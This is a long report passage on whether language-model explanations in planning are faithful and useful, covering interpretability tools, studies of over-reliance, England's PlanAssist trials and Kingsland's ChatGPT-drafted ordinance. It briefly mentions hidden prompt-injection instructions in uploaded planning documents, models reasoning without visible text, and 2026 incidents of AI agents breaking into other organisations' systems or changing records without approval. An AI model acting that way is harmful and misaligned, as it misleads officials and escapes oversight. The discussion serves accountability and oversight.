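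Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on problems where its tools can help within about 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's activity into text has gone better. The translations are good enough for Anthropic to use in its own safety checks, but not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes these tools more urgent. A Google DeepMind team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

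A planning office could use the tools to help decide what to investigate, but not yet to certify that a rationale is complete. The tools also require access to a model's activations, which companies do not normally give to customers. An office that runs an open model on its own computers has this access, and the developers of both tools have released versions for some open models.

None of the experiments described here examined a land-use plan. In the three-plot example, researchers could look for activity that represents the older residents just before the planner chooses a site for the park, weaken it, and count how often the planner still chooses plot A. As with deleting sentences, they would need a comparison, so they would also weaken some unrelated activity by the same amount. Weakening activity leaves the prompt intact, so it avoids some of the problems with unnatural prompts that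 deletion can cause.

A real district such as Huilongguan would be much harder, because the minimum numbers make the choices depend on one another. The planner may put a school on plot 2 partly because it has already used better sites for something else, so researchers would have to trace those choices too.

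## Studies of people who read and use explanations

An explanation can be faithful without helping the people who read it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people find faults in a plan or improve it, and whether they lead people to trust it too much.

Very little of this research concerns land use. Yong and colleagues asked professors of urban planning and ordinary residents to judge 50 samples of GPT-3.5's satisfaction ratings and its reasons for them. The professors' judgements matched the model's exactly in 84% of cases and the residents' in 86%. So the reasons were plausible, but the study didn't include deliberately bad reasons to test whether readers would notice them. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) compares language models with professional planners' judgement, which tests the models rather than their readers. *Beyond the Townhall* asked participants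 whether a language-model guide had helped them understand the facts, but people can think they understand something when they don't. The better evidence comes from studies of errands, robot routes, hiring and writing.

### Finding faults

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people each worked on six everyday errands in a simulation. For each errand, GPT-3.5 wrote a numbered plan, and software turned each main step into an action such as booking a flight. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the actions, some could do both, and some neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result.

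The trust figures in the table come from the two groups that could not edit the plan. The last two columns come from groups that could not correct the actions.

| Errand | Quality of original plan (out of 5) | People who trusted it | Quality after editing | Right result, original plan | Right result, edited plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 80–89% | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% |
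| Credit card payment | 3 | 79–89% | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90–97% | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94–97% | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% |
| Flights | 5 | 84–87% | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% |

On average, about 87% of people trusted the plans, whether the plans were correct or flawed. The clearest case is the currency plan, which put two exchanges into one step. The software carried out only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange. The tutorial had explained the one-action limit, yet at least four in five people trusted the plan.

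The other two flawed plans are weaker evidence. The credit card plan gave the right result 78% of the time, so people had fair grounds for trusting it. The study also had no group that saw a result without a plan, so it can't show whether a readable plan is better or worse than none. It does show that people can read a short, clear plan and miss what is wrong with it. GPT-3.5 is an old model. A newer one would make fewer mistakes of this kind, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

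Explanations did seem to help in a smaller study. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people accepted or rejected plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Some plans came from GPT-4o, which was right half the time, and others from a classical planner, a search program that was always right. People judged 76% of GPT-4o's plans correctly without explanations and 88% with them.

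However, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and each one stated whether the plan was right. For example, people read that one plan was wrong because the robot never took the fourth ball to the first room. People without explanations had to judge the plan before they learned this. Surprisingly, people who had just read the answer still got 12% of cases wrong. A language-model planner that knew which of its plans were wrong would presumably not propose them, so we can learn little from this result about the reasons such a planner writes.

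The evidence for classical planners is no better on this point. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), 27 people judged a robot's routes through a building and could ask what the robot knew about the floor map that they did not. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that most people correctly judged whether the routes were valid and as good as possible. But none of the routes in the 2018 study was incorrect, so a participant could have judged validity perfectly by approving every route.

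### Improving a plan

Of the 121 people whom He and colleagues allowed to edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits improved the currency plan a little but made the television repair plan and all three correct plans slightly worse. People who could both edit the plan and correct the actions got the right result in 56% of errands, compared with 54% when the software did everything. They also reported a heavier mental load.

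Correcting the actions made a clear difference only for the trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the software often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. When people could step in at that point, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%, which is still low given that the request was on the screen.

Newer studies of how people revise language models' plans are small. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) had 13 people correct plans that could contain errors, and *CogInstrument* (2026) had 12 people compare ordinary chat with an interface that lays out the reasoning behind a plan. Both groups used language models regularly, so their results are weak evidence of how well residents would do at these tasks.

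The evidence is stronger for classical planners. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested a planner that answers questions such as "Why does the plan not satisfy property p?" by naming what people would have to give up to get it. The study recruited 100 people for each of three planning problems. People who could see these answers found better trade-offs than people who could not.

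In a later study, *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model makes such answers more useful. They asked 131 people to plan a parent's afternoon. In a simplified version of the task, shopping is worth one point, cooking dinner two, and taking the children to a match three, but there is no time for both dinner and the match. If someone asks how to fit in dinner, the planner works out that they would have to drop the match. The real task had 19 goals, 224 sets of goals that could not be met together, and a best possible score of 27. Only the participants knew what each goal was worth.

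Half of the participants chose questions from a fixed list and got answers in fixed wording. The other half could ask anything, and GPT-4.1-mini passed their questions to the planner and put the planner's answers into ordinary language. The same planner produced the explanations for both groups, so the groups differed mainly in how people asked questions and how the answers were worded.

| | Fixed questions and answers | Language-model conversation |
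|---|---|---|
| Average score (best possible 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who found the best plan | 13.8% | 15.2% |
| Questions asked per person | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores could easily be chance, so the language model did not clearly improve anyone's plan. But people who had used the conversation rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. The language model may matter more outside an experiment, because a resident who would never open a list of technical questions might well click on a suggested one. In a pilot study, ordinary users had struggled to think of questions, and in the main study the language model had suggested 62% of the questions that the conversation group asked. The language model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly.

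### Explanations that help people act

Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied a different kind of explanation, which tells people how to do something. They ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their predictions before collecting the data. The task was to find a treasure in a maze-like dungeon, and there were 24 maps.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw each map in full and wrote a message to guide a partner who could see only the squares nearby. This produced 1,200 messages. A language model then turned each message into instructions for a simulated walker, and the researchers scored the message *e* on map *w* as

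*U*(*e*, *w*) = −α · Replans − β · Shortest path + γ · Success rate.

A message scores well if the walker rarely needs the message translated again, can reach the treasure by a short path, and usually gets there. The researchers used the scores to pick a good, a medium and a bad message for each map.

A second group of 50 people rated these messages, and their ratings followed the same order. A third group of 50 searched for the treasure without a message, and a fourth group of 150 searched with one. Messages shortened the path by 7.7 steps on average. Among people who had a message, each increase in quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, shortened the path by about another 3.7 steps.

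People took about 25 steps when the message described what to do, such as which way to turn, and about 34 when it did not. On average, they rated messages that gave only the treasure's location 25 for helpfulness, compared with 62 for messages with only directions and 64 for messages with both. On difficult maps, directions worked best when combined with a landmark or a description of the goal, probably because people could then recover from a wrong turn.

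These experiments show that good explanations help people act, and that researchers can measure this help by watching what people do. They don't show whether a language model's account of itself is true, because people wrote all the messages, and they were describing a route rather than explaining a choice they had made. A planning office could still use the method. If a note about a park is meant to help residents propose a better site, the office can check whether residents who read the note propose better sites than those who don't.

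The study also found that messages people rated as helpful did not always work, although only for the simulated walker. People rated fifteen messages highly, but the walker reached the treasure in less than 70% of its attempts when following them. These messages were about twice as long as the 19 with the opposite pattern, and far more of them gave exact numbers of steps. A single misjudged step early on could put the walker off course for the rest of the route.

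### More trust than the advice deserves

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when one should have rejected it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) measured how showing a model's reasoning affects over-reliance. In their preregistered experiment, 752 people played hiring managers and earned a small payment for each correct decision. Participants first decided on their own whether to hire a candidate, then saw a recommendation from the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final decision. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw brief reasoning, and a third also saw long reasoning.

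In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the model both had information on each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also learned how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, the most important of the three factors. The model lacked this information, and the researchers told participants so, which gave them good reason to overrule it more often.

| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
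|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the model, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups overruled the model more often once they knew more than it did. But people who saw its reasoning overruled it less often, siding with it about four more times in every 100 decisions, and they benefited less from what they knew. Part of the smaller gain may be because the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half, which left less room for improvement. The effect is modest, but it appeared even though people had been warned about the missing fact and had already made their own decision. The length of the reasoning made no real difference.

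Residents often know things that the planner doesn't. One of them may know that the path to a proposed school floods every winter, which is not on any map the planner received. Councils consult residents partly to learn such things. But if the model's note on the school is persuasive enough, the resident may assume that the planner already took the flooding into account. Nobody has tested this with a land-use plan, and a resident who cares about her own street may be harder to persuade than someone playing a hiring manager.

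Chen, Yang and colleagues found no such rise in trust when they added explanations to GPT-4o's plans. The two results are compatible, because the explanations of GPT-4o's plans described the plans' faults, while the reasoning in the hiring experiment always supported the model's recommendation. The notes in a language model's land-use plan are like the reasoning in the hiring experiment, since they give reasons for the school on plot 2 and leave out its drawbacks.

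Trust can also rise when a planner offers to revise a plan. In another part of Chen, Yang and colleagues' study, people chose a step and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for plans without this option, while the share of correct judgements fell from 76% to 69%. With 30 participants, neither difference was statistically significant, but they suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected.

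Explanations from optimisers and classical planners can also please people without informing them. *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (2024) tested such explanations on schedules for two imaginary smart-home users. In both cases, people who saw the explanations were significantly more satisfied with the schedule than people who did not. The two groups' scores for understanding it did not differ significantly, though in one case the difference was close to significant. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), 130 people compared explanations of a meeting schedule and clearly preferred the shorter ones, but this does not show that they learned as much from them.

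*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* tests whether explanations reduce people's desire to complain. A company might reasonably want that effect, but a council should be more careful, because some complaints are correct and an explanation that discourages them makes the plan worse.

### Prompting people to check

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the common argument that over-reliance is a fault of the interface and that a better one would make people check the plan. The study had 214 participants and five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task, people saw a plan by GPT-4o and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

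Participants were in one of four groups. The first picked a step of the plan and said what the model was assuming. The second chose the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. The third did both exercises, and the fourth only clicked a button to continue. Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the fault.

People who thought about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. The difference was small but statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked the button, which is the comparison a planning office would care about. People rated doing both exercises as most helpful, but doing both did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

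The paper's appendix ranks the groups in exactly the reverse order from the main text. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it reports accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both exercises, 52% for no exercise and 58% for "what if". It also reverses the finding that people were less accurate on tasks with planted faults. Most likely, one of the two analyses counted right answers as wrong. If the mistake is in the appendix, the assumptions exercise probably helped, but until someone corrects the paper, the study is weak support for using such prompts.

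Of the 12 other people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, only four read the plan first. Five went straight to the draft, and three looked at the plan only when they needed to. The exercises did make people look at steps they had skipped. Residents who receive a map with notes will probably look at the map first too, and many may never read the notes.

Earlier research is more encouraging about prompts. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2021 experiment found that making people engage with a decision before they accepted a machine's advice reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people most disliked the versions that worked best. A council would struggle to impose such exercises on residents in a public consultation, because they can stop reading at any time, but it could require them of its own officers.

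Showing the evidence behind each claim has had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in a language model's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less than when they used an ordinary interface, by a little under half a standard deviation, but there was no significant change in how much they relied on its answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which summarises controlled studies of this kind, reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the evidence behind them is weak. So a note that cites a planning guideline may look better supported than it is, unless the reader opens the guideline.

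### Public trust in automated decisions

Most residents will never review a plan in detail, so they mainly have to decide whether to trust the council that adopted it. Many people are already wary of government use of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,198 people about tax, welfare and bail decisions, 49% of responses favoured less use of AI by government, 32% favoured the current level and 19% favoured more.

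Giving reasons seems to increase trust. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) used two imaginary cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, to test two parts of transparency: accessibility (whether outsiders can examine the algorithm) and explainability (whether the decision comes with reasons people can follow). Explainability raised trust, while accessibility seemed to matter little. FORRT, which records replications, lists a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues as mixed. It confirmed the effect of explanations but found that accessibility mattered as well.

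*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant later work. It tested a mock version of a program that the Dutch police use to give recommendations to citizens, in two representative surveys of 717 and 1,005 people. In the first, explaining the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second tested explanations that tell people what to do to get the result they want. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues conclude that explanations of any form increase trust, and suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation is like.

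*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues. More detailed explanations made an automated decision seem fairer, but did not make people more willing to use the system again.

Each of these decisions concerns one person's visa, benefits or dealings with the police. A land-use plan affects thousands of people who want different things, and an explanation that satisfies someone who gains a park may not satisfy someone who loses a clinic. Still, if almost any explanation raises trust, a council that adds a one-sentence explanation for every plot will probably gain some trust, whether or not the explanations are true. This trust would not show that residents had checked the reasons and found them sound.

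## Language models in planning offices

PlanAssist is a program that helps planning officers in England assess householder applications, which are requests for permission to alter a single home, for instance with an extension or a loft conversion. It uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to check applications against planning policy and draft the officer's report. Its trials show officials using a language model's written reasons in real decisions. They cannot show whether a language model would lay out a district well or revise a layout without needless changes, because PlanAssist does not design land-use plans.

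### How PlanAssist handles an application

The program was first called Augmented Planning Decisions. According to *Building better planning*, by the government's Incubator for AI (i.AI), the government opened the tender in November 2025 and awarded the contract in February 2026 to Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and Faculty, a British AI company. Trials began in early May in Barnet and Camden, two London boroughs, and in Dorset, which is mostly rural. The contract is worth £8.2 million, according to the government's press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026). Each bidder had to build a working prototype for planners and other experts to assess, according to *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), a post on the housing ministry's MHCLG Digital blog.

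*How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system* (Maltby and Leow, 2026), written by two directors at Faculty, describes the program as a team of AI agents that does administrative work for each officer. That description and Google DeepMind's account together give roughly these steps.

1. The program takes the main facts from the application, points out anything missing and compares the details with local maps.
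2. It finds the national and local policies that apply to the site.
3. It summarises the comments from neighbours and from the bodies that the council consults.
4. It assesses the proposal against each policy and cites the passages it refers to.
5. It recommends approval, approval with conditions, or refusal, and drafts a report with the reasons and any conditions.

The officer then checks the draft, changes it where necessary and makes the decision.

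This is a much narrower task than planning Huilongguan. The applicant has already designed the extension, and the program chooses among three recommendations rather than 8<sup>42</sup> possible layouts. Its recommendations can also be compared with a long record of past decisions, since English councils receive about 350,000 applications a year, nearly 70% of them from householders.

The third step is hard partly because of how complaints about applications are now written. Maltby and Leow write that AI tools generate many of them, and that there are more complaints than ever. According to Planning Portal's *Planning news 13 November 2025* (2025), some of these letters reportedly cite case law and appeal decisions that do not exist. A language model may therefore be summarising text that another model made up, and an officer who reads only the summary could mistake an invented appeal decision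 for a real one.

### Citations, editable reasons and an audit trail

The main claims about transparency come from Google DeepMind. In *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, Larter and Thacker (2026) write that the program gives officers exact citations to check and lets them edit its reasoning. They add that it records its work at every step, which creates "a clear chain of thought and a robust audit trail for every decision".

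The citations are probably the most useful of these. Suppose the draft recommends approving a two-storey extension because it complies with the 45-degree rule, a common guideline that an extension should not cross a line drawn at 45 degrees from the middle of the neighbour's nearest window. The officer or a neighbour can check whether the council's policy includes this rule, then measure the line on the drawing. This is a far better reason than "near subway station", because it refers to a published standard and can be shown to be wrong.

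However, a correct citation does not show that the rule led to the recommendation, or that the draft covers everything relevant. *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), an article by the British architecture and planning practice Urbanist Architecture, warns that a summary of objections could favour polished letters over a badly written one with a valid point. If the summary omits the neighbour's letter about a second, smaller window for this reason, the assessment can be wrong even if every citation in the draft is accurate. Urbanist Architecture therefore advises officers to look for omissions as carefully as they check conclusions, which means going back to the drawings and the letters.

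Being able to edit the model's reasoning is useful when a council has to defend a decision. The council needs the officer's own reasons, and once an officer has rewritten a reason, it is the officer's statement and no longer the model's explanation of itself. But anyone who later wants to know how much the model contributed will need the original draft as well as the final text, and Urbanist Architecture lists overwritten versions among the things that could make a mistake hard to trace.

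It is less clear what the audit trail contains. By "chain of thought", Larter and Thacker may mean the model's reasoning text or only a log of actions, such as which documents the program opened and which policies it retrieved. Software can log its actions accurately, whereas reasoning text can leave out what influenced the model. But even an accurate log doesn't show whether a policy the program opened affected its recommendation.

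Maltby and Leow promise that officers can click on each part of the analysis to see which information the system is using, "so everything can be validated and audited". Officers can validate the information this way, but they would need a counterfactual test to find out whether the system used it. Such a test would be easier here than for a land-use plan. Testers could take old applications, move an extension a metre closer to the neighbour's window, and check whether the recommendation changes when the rule requires it to.

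Applicants could also influence a draft by hiding an instruction to the program in an uploaded document, a risk that Urbanist Architecture mentions. If the program followed the instruction, the log would show only that it had opened the document, and the draft would presumably cite planning policies as usual. The risk is hypothetical, and there are no reports of this happening with PlanAssist, but testing it with harmless hidden instructions would take little effort.

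### What the 58% figure measures

The first results came out on 31 October 2026. Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, report that PlanAssist reduced the time officers take to assess householder applications by up to 58%. According to Urbanist Architecture, the government also gives a figure of 58%, but for time spent on "key planning tasks", and Google describes it as a reduction in the average time officers spend on assessment. "Up to" suggests a best result, perhaps for one council or one kind of task, while "average" suggests a typical one. Both may be true, but they would lead a council to expect different savings.

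Because of these results, the government extended the programme to 15 councils. It added 12, more than the nine the ministry mentioned in June or the maximum of ten in that month's press release. The new councils join in three groups during a 12-month trial on live applications. The government wants to offer PlanAssist to every council in England by the end of 2027, though councils will be free to decline it. Five of the 15 are in London, where an Assembly committee is continuing an investigation into AI in planning, as the London Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) announced in November.

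The 58% saving applies to work on the assessment, not to the wait for a decision. If an officer spends five hours on a case spread over eight weeks, the saving is just under three hours. The government hopes to cut the wait from eight weeks to four, but neighbours normally have 21 days to comment, and an application may also wait for revised drawings or a consultee's reply.

The figure for time saved also doesn't measure quality. Urbanist Architecture's account of the October announcement includes no error rate, no count of how often officers changed the drafts or overruled a recommendation, and no test of whether the reasons given for a recommendation were the ones that produced it. i.AI has published a full evaluation report on Extract, a related program that turns old planning documents into data, according to MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026). A similar evaluation of PlanAssist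 would be much more useful than another figure for time saved.

Such an evaluation would need to count errors as well as edits. Suppose officers change 6% of drafts. It could be that 6% were wrong and the officers caught them all, but if 10% were wrong, the officers missed at least four in every ten faulty drafts. Someone would have to review a sample of the drafts independently to find out which.

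The time saved is also hard to interpret. The program may have found documents that officers used to hunt for, which would save time without weakening their review. But if officers stopped reading the letters because there was a summary, they gave up part of the check that is supposed to make the program safe. Larter and Thacker say that officers review every line the program generates. The ministry's long-term goal is "near instant processing for routine decisions", and it is hard to see how an officer could review every line of a report that quickly. The government will eventually have to choose between full review and near-instant processing, or decide that some cases need less review.

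### The duty to give reasons

An English council must give reasons when it refuses planning permission or attaches conditions to a grant. It has no general duty to give reasons for the grant itself, but there are important exceptions. When an officer grants permission under powers delegated by the council, regulations from 2014 require a written record of the reasons and any alternatives the officer considered and rejected. Officers already decided most householder applications, and since 31 October 2026 a national scheme has required officers, not committees, to decide straightforward ones (Designing Buildings, *National Scheme of Delegation*, 2026). In these cases, no committee will question the officer's report before the decision.

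The leading case on reasons for granting planning permission is *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2017. A developer wanted to build more than 500 homes in a protected landscape near Dover. The council's officers advised a smaller number to limit the damage, but the planning committee approved the full scheme, and its minutes did not properly explain why. CPRE Kent, a countryside charity, challenged the permission in court and won.

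The environmental rules for such a large project already required reasons, but the Supreme Court also held that fairness can require a council to give reasons even where no legislation does. This is typically the case when a council goes against its officers' advice and approves a controversial scheme that departs from an important policy. The reasons can be short, but they must not leave "room for genuine doubt" about what the council decided and why.

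Few loft conversions will meet the conditions for this wider duty, but the case helps to explain what reasons are for. Someone who loses a planning decision needs to know whether there are grounds to challenge it. A refused applicant can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, the national body for planning appeals, where an inspector looks at the case afresh. A neighbour cannot appeal against a permission and can only go to court, which checks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was a good one. The written reasons may therefore be the neighbour's only practical way to find out that the council overlooked something.

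An inspector examines a council's local land-use plan, and national policy has for years required the plan to be "justified", meaning that it is an appropriate strategy given the reasonable alternatives and the evidence. This comes close to requiring a contrastive explanation, that is, an account of why the council chose this plan over the alternatives, which a language model's sentence beside each plot would not provide.

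The Planning Inspectorate also has guidance on AI, but it covers evidence that people submit to the Inspectorate, for instance in an appeal. In the first version, published in 2024, the Inspectorate asked people to declare where they had used AI to create or alter material. Urbanist Architecture notes that they remain responsible for the accuracy of that material, and that the guidance does not set rules for a council's own software. In the June press release, the Inspectorate's interim chief executive called human control and oversight the "golden rule" for AI use and promised to keep the guidance under review. The guidance assigns responsibility to a person but does not require anyone to show what produced the AI's output.

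### When an officer adopts the draft

A court asks why the council made its decision, whereas a test of faithfulness examines what led the model to write its draft. These reasons can differ without anyone having done anything wrong. Suppose PlanAssist recommends approving the two-storey extension because the application resembles others that succeeded, and mentions the 45-degree rule because such reports usually do. The officer then measures the line and approves the application because the extension stays clear of it. The model's explanation was unfaithful, but the council has a genuine reason that the officer can defend.

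Planning already depends on people adopting each other's reasons. When a committee follows its officer's recommendation, courts normally treat the reasons in the officer's report as the committee's own. Officers also reuse standard paragraphs that someone else wrote years ago. It would be odd to object to a sound reason only because a language model suggested it.

This defence of PlanAssist has a limit, though. The Supreme Court asked what the council decided and why, and courts are wary of reasons that a council gives only after someone has challenged its decision. The law therefore does require a kind of faithfulness from the council, though not from the model. If the officer approves the extension because the program recommended it, and never looks at the neighbour's window, then compliance with the 45-degree rule is not the council's reason, even if the extension complies and the officer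 has signed the report. Since only the program's recommendation would have decided the case, it would matter a great deal why the program made it.

Most decisions will probably fall between these two. An officer can check the 45-degree line independently, because the draft doesn't affect the measurement. Judging independently whether an extension would look out of place in the street is harder. An officer who has just read a confident paragraph saying that it would fit in may agree partly because of that paragraph, while sincerely regarding the judgement as their own. The hiring managers in Chen, Gao and Liang's experiment sided with a model more often after reading its reasoning. Officers can also weigh a consideration that the draft omits only if they notice it themselves.

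The ministry says that the balancing of competing considerations "remains with the officer, and that will not change". The Royal Town Planning Institute, the planners' professional body, had made a similar demand about Extract a year earlier in *AI tool for planning must support, not replace planners’ discretion*. But a program that recommends approval and drafts the reasons has already weighed those considerations provisionally, so the officer starts from the program's answer rather than from the file.

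A council could run a counterfactual test on its officers, instead of on the model, to measure how much a draft's recommendation affects their decisions. It would need a borderline application for an extension from the past and 40 officers who had not seen it. Half would get a draft recommending approval and half a draft recommending refusal, each with accurate citations. If 11 of the first 20 officers and 10 of the second 20 approved the extension, they would seem to be using their own judgement. If 15 in the first group and only five in the second approved it, the draft would have determined the decision for about half of the officers, even though each of them would have signed a report full of respectable reasons.

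The results would also show where adoption is safe. If officers resisted wrong drafts about measurements but followed wrong drafts about the look of a street, the council could let the program draft the assessments of measurements and ask officers to write the assessments of appearance before seeing its output. The 12-month trial would be a good time to test this.

### The Kingsland transcripts

Councils know about PlanAssist and have agreed to test it, but officials elsewhere simply use a chatbot. Steven Hsieh's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026) describes how Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, used ChatGPT to help run the city of about 20,000 people. One result was a local law on data centres, which is close to land-use planning because it sets standards for one kind of development.

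Spell had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no standards for them. He found regulations proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, and on 23 December 2025 he gave them to ChatGPT with the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia". ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. The city council voted on the ordinance less than three months later. Before the vote, one member said, "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work on that". The ordinance passed by three votes to none.

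According to Hsieh, ChatGPT had written and edited most of the ordinance, including the noise and water standards and the preamble. A preamble usually sets out why a law is needed, so the stated reasons for this one came largely from a language model. The council adopted the ordinance in a public vote, when at least one member did not know who had written the text. That vote is poor evidence that the council had weighed the reasons in the preamble and found them persuasive.

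Small cities commonly copy their neighbours' rules, and the DeKalb draft may have been a sensible place to start. Spell told Hsieh that ChatGPT let him hand off routine work and spend more time in the field. Unusually, the public can see how the text was written. Hsieh filed more than 150 requests with over 120 local governments for transcripts of chatbot sessions used in writing laws. Some refused, many are still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. Spell handed over his whole history of 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026, or more than 50 a month.

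A resident of Kingsland who objects to the noise limit can now check whether the number was copied from the DeKalb draft or changed, which the ordinance alone would not show. If it was changed, she can look for the message in which Spell asked for the change. If he never asked, the figure came from the model, and she can reasonably ask the council what evidence supports it. The transcript doesn't show why the model chose that figure, and any reason ChatGPT gave when asked would be another self-explanation. But to challenge the limit, she may only need to show that no person in the city had a reason for it.

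The prompts are also evidence about the official. In one session, Spell asked ChatGPT to help "reword this [email] without sound like we broke the law". This shows one purpose of the rewording, which a reader of the finished email could not have known, though it does not show that the city had broken the law. Most research on faithfulness examines whether a model hides its reasons, but here the polished text could hide a person's reasons, which were visible in his prompts.

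This is a strong argument for keeping prompts and drafts. It also shows that people cannot rely on getting a record that nobody has to publish, since 150 requests produced only one complete set of transcripts. Larter and Thacker describe PlanAssist's audit trail as a support for the planning officer, but do not say whether applicants or neighbours will be able to read it. English residents could ask for it under freedom of information law, but exemptions may apply, and a neighbour has only six weeks to challenge a planning permission in court.

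### Scrutiny, access and public trust

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), published by the legal website Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue more broadly that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that progress in AI's capabilities must not come at the expense of "scrutability", the ability to examine how it works. They open with examples of AI agents that broke into other organisations' computer systems during 2026. In such incidents, an agent's written reasoning may be the best evidence investigators have of what it was trying to do.

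Planning decisions are different because a council always remains responsible for them. If the officer has a good independent reason for approving an extension, the model's opacity does the neighbour little harm. O'Keefe and Winter's argument is much more relevant when officers rely on the draft, since a council can be responsible for a decision that nobody there can explain. It also matters when many councils use the same program. An officer who corrects a bad draft fixes only one case, but a model that misreads a policy or slightly favours well-written applications may do so in thousands. No single report would reveal this, so someone would have to examine the program itself or compare its recommendations across many applications.

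Tom Sanchez, who writes about planning and technology, draws more practical lessons from the same incidents in Planetizen's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). He warns that planning offices use assistants built on similar models, which could go wrong in similar ways. The damage will usually be smaller, such as an unapproved email or a wrongly changed permit record. The remedies he emphasises are better oversight and limits on what an AI can access. An audit trail is excellent evidence for failures of this type even if it gives no reasons, because the question is who changed the record and when.

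Sanchez's larger concern is public trust. He cites a survey by PayIt, a company that sells software to governments, in which nearly 90% of respondents said that local governments should always disclose their use of AI. Only 32% would let an AI agent handle government services for them. These figures don't show whether people also want an explanation of how the AI works.

Sanchez also mentions that Honolulu now requires applicants for most residential projects to put their plans through CivCheck, an AI pre-review program, before they apply for a permit. He thinks this is a smart use of the technology, and it may well save people from submitting faulty plans. But if an applicant changes a design because the program flagged it, the city may never rule on the original, so no officer has to endorse the flag or give reasons for it. The applicant then sees only the program's explanation, even if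 the flag was mistaken.
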